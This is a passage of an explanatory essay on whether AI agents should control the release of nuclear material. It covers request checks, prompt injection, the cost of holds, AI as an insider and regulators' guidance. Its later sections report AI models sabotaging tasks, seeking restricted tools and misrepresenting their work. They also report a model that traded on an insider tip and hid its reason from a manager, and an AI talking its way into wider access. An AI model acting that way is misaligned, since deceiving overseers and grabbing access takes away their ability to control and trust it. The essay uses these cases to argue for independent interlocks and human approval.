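| Does the work exist? | The project plan, from someone other than the requester | Two people are lying, or the plan has changed |
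| Does the amount fit? | The number of fuel rods and the plutonium in each | The requester has inflated the number of rods |

An agent can catch a careless lie by comparing the amount of material requested with the amount the plan needs. If someone requests 4 kg of plutonium for 20 rods with 50 grams each, the work needs only 1 kg, and the agent should ask about the other 3 kg. If the plan lists 80 rods, the amounts match, and the agent has to find out from somebody independent whether the laboratory really intends to make 80. The foreign seller in GAO's test made a similar check by asking the state about the buyer's licence instead of trusting the copy.

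The request itself could also be an attack. Lackner and Zarka list prompt injection, in which text supplied by an attacker redirects the model's behaviour, among the risks of generative AI. It is therefore risky to let an agent that reads outside documents also control a latch. It would be safer to let the agent collect the evidence and recommend a decision, while a separate interlock keeps the container locked until a person who has seen the evidence approves the request.

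When in doubt, the agent should hold the material and ask a person to confirm, because a mistaken hold is easier to reverse than a mistaken release. The operator can end a hold an hour later by opening the latch, but plutonium released by mistake has to be found first.

### The cost of refusing

A hold can also do harm, particularly in medicine. Molybdenum-99, which supplies material for diagnostic scans, loses about 22% of its activity in a day. Iridium-192, which hospitals use to treat some tumours, loses only about 1%, but a one-day delay still means that a patient due that morning misses the treatment. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a test-fuel project can normally wait a few days.

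A rough calculation shows when a hold is worthwhile. Suppose a day's delay to a strong medical source costs $50,000, and one in 1,000 false requests, if released, leads to a dirty bomb that causes $24 billion in damage, the lower of Sandia's estimates. Each false release costs $24 million on average, or 480 times as much as a delay. If a person would catch the false requests, holding every request saves money when more than about one in 480 is false. The rate could well be lower for repeat orders from a known hospital, so a manager might approve a year's deliveries in advance and let an interlock release each one on its date, but a first order from an unknown company is worth delaying.

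These probabilities are guesses, so nobody could calibrate an agent on them precisely. The operator can more easily reduce the harm from holding a request by keeping someone on call at night to review it, and by setting a shorter review deadline for medical material. If the deadline passes, the request should go to another person, and the material should not be released automatically. The agent must also hold few enough requests for people to read them.

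### An insider that is not a person

Giving an AI system access to a vault creates another insider. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the US government should treat AI models in sensitive posts as insiders. Most programmes against insider threats define an insider as a person or personnel, so they may not cover software. By contrast, the word "individuals" in the two-person rule keeps software out of a post for which those programmes would not have checked it.

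In laboratory tests, AI models have sabotaged tasks, tried to gain access to restricted tools and misrepresented what they had done. Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, accept that models may not behave in real use as they do in adversarial experiments. They still call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human insiders. That goes too far, because a program without a robot cannot carry a can of material out under a coat, as a person can. However, the same model may work at fifty sites, unlike a human employee.

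Martin and Mercer show how an AI's access could grow. People tend to accumulate access rights as they change jobs, and an AI could persuade a manager that it needs more access to do its work. If an agent that schedules plutonium transfers keeps finding mismatches in the inventory, letting it correct them would save time. But the agent would then both move the material and keep the records, the same combination of duties that helped Smirnov at Luch.

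Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model under the conditions of its job, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if it evades the tests and monitoring. The controls matter most for a vault because they do not depend on predicting what the model will do. An agent with no connection to the latch cannot open it, whether an attack, a misunderstanding or an unintended goal leads it to try.

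Pistillo and colleagues add that AI models have occasionally behaved anomalously in ordinary use too. Martin and Mercer describe two cases of misbehaviour, neither involving a nuclear system. In a test, a language model traded shares on an insider tip, although its instructions suggested that the company disapproved of such trades, and then hid the reason from its manager. In China, a robot persuaded 12 other robots to leave their posts after asking how long they worked and offering them a home. The robot case is relevant to the two-person rule, because a second agent is no safeguard if the first can persuade it to go along.

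### What regulators say

Regulators have not banned AI from making custody decisions, but their published guidance favours an advisory role. In 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators issued a joint paper on AI. The text from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation covers existing engineering principles, human factors, and the design, upkeep and documentation of AI systems. Lackner and Zarka describe the paper's central framework, which considers an AI's autonomy together with the consequences of its failure. AI that gives advice is easy to accept where failure would have minor consequences, but a highly autonomous system is inadvisable in a safety function where the consequences would be severe. Lackner and Zarka suggest limiting AI to advice and analysis. The framework concerns safety, but a program with authority to release plutonium from custody would also rank high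 on both autonomy and consequences.

The three regulators did not expect standards specific to AI soon. Until such standards exist, they regard existing nuclear standards as "a starting point", according to World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*. The NRC examined its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and in October 2024 it found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. Its website still gave that position in November 2026. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence". NRC's *Super Intelligence* attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026 and says the new term covers the same technologies.

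A commentary in Fierce Network argues that by researching AI, the NRC implicitly admits that AI differs from ordinary software. This is compatible with a rule that clearly states the required level of security, because the NRC may still lack a reliable way to test whether an AI system reaches it. Some of that testing work has begun. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international exercise in which participants prepared a mock safety, security and safeguards case for an AI system that monitors a power plant in real time.

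Nuclear companies mostly use AI for paperwork. iXBT's *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by IEEE Spectrum, states that nearly all of America's 94 operating reactors have access to AI tools and most have started using them. The tools search archives and draft reports for regulators. Trey Lauderdale, whose company Atomic Canyon sells one of them, expects that people will be needed for the foreseeable future to make decisions about running reactors. His caution is more credible because he would presumably gain from selling a more autonomous product.

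If an American company asked the NRC to let an AI replace one of the two people at a plutonium vault, the company would need to show how often the AI and the remaining person miss the same violation.
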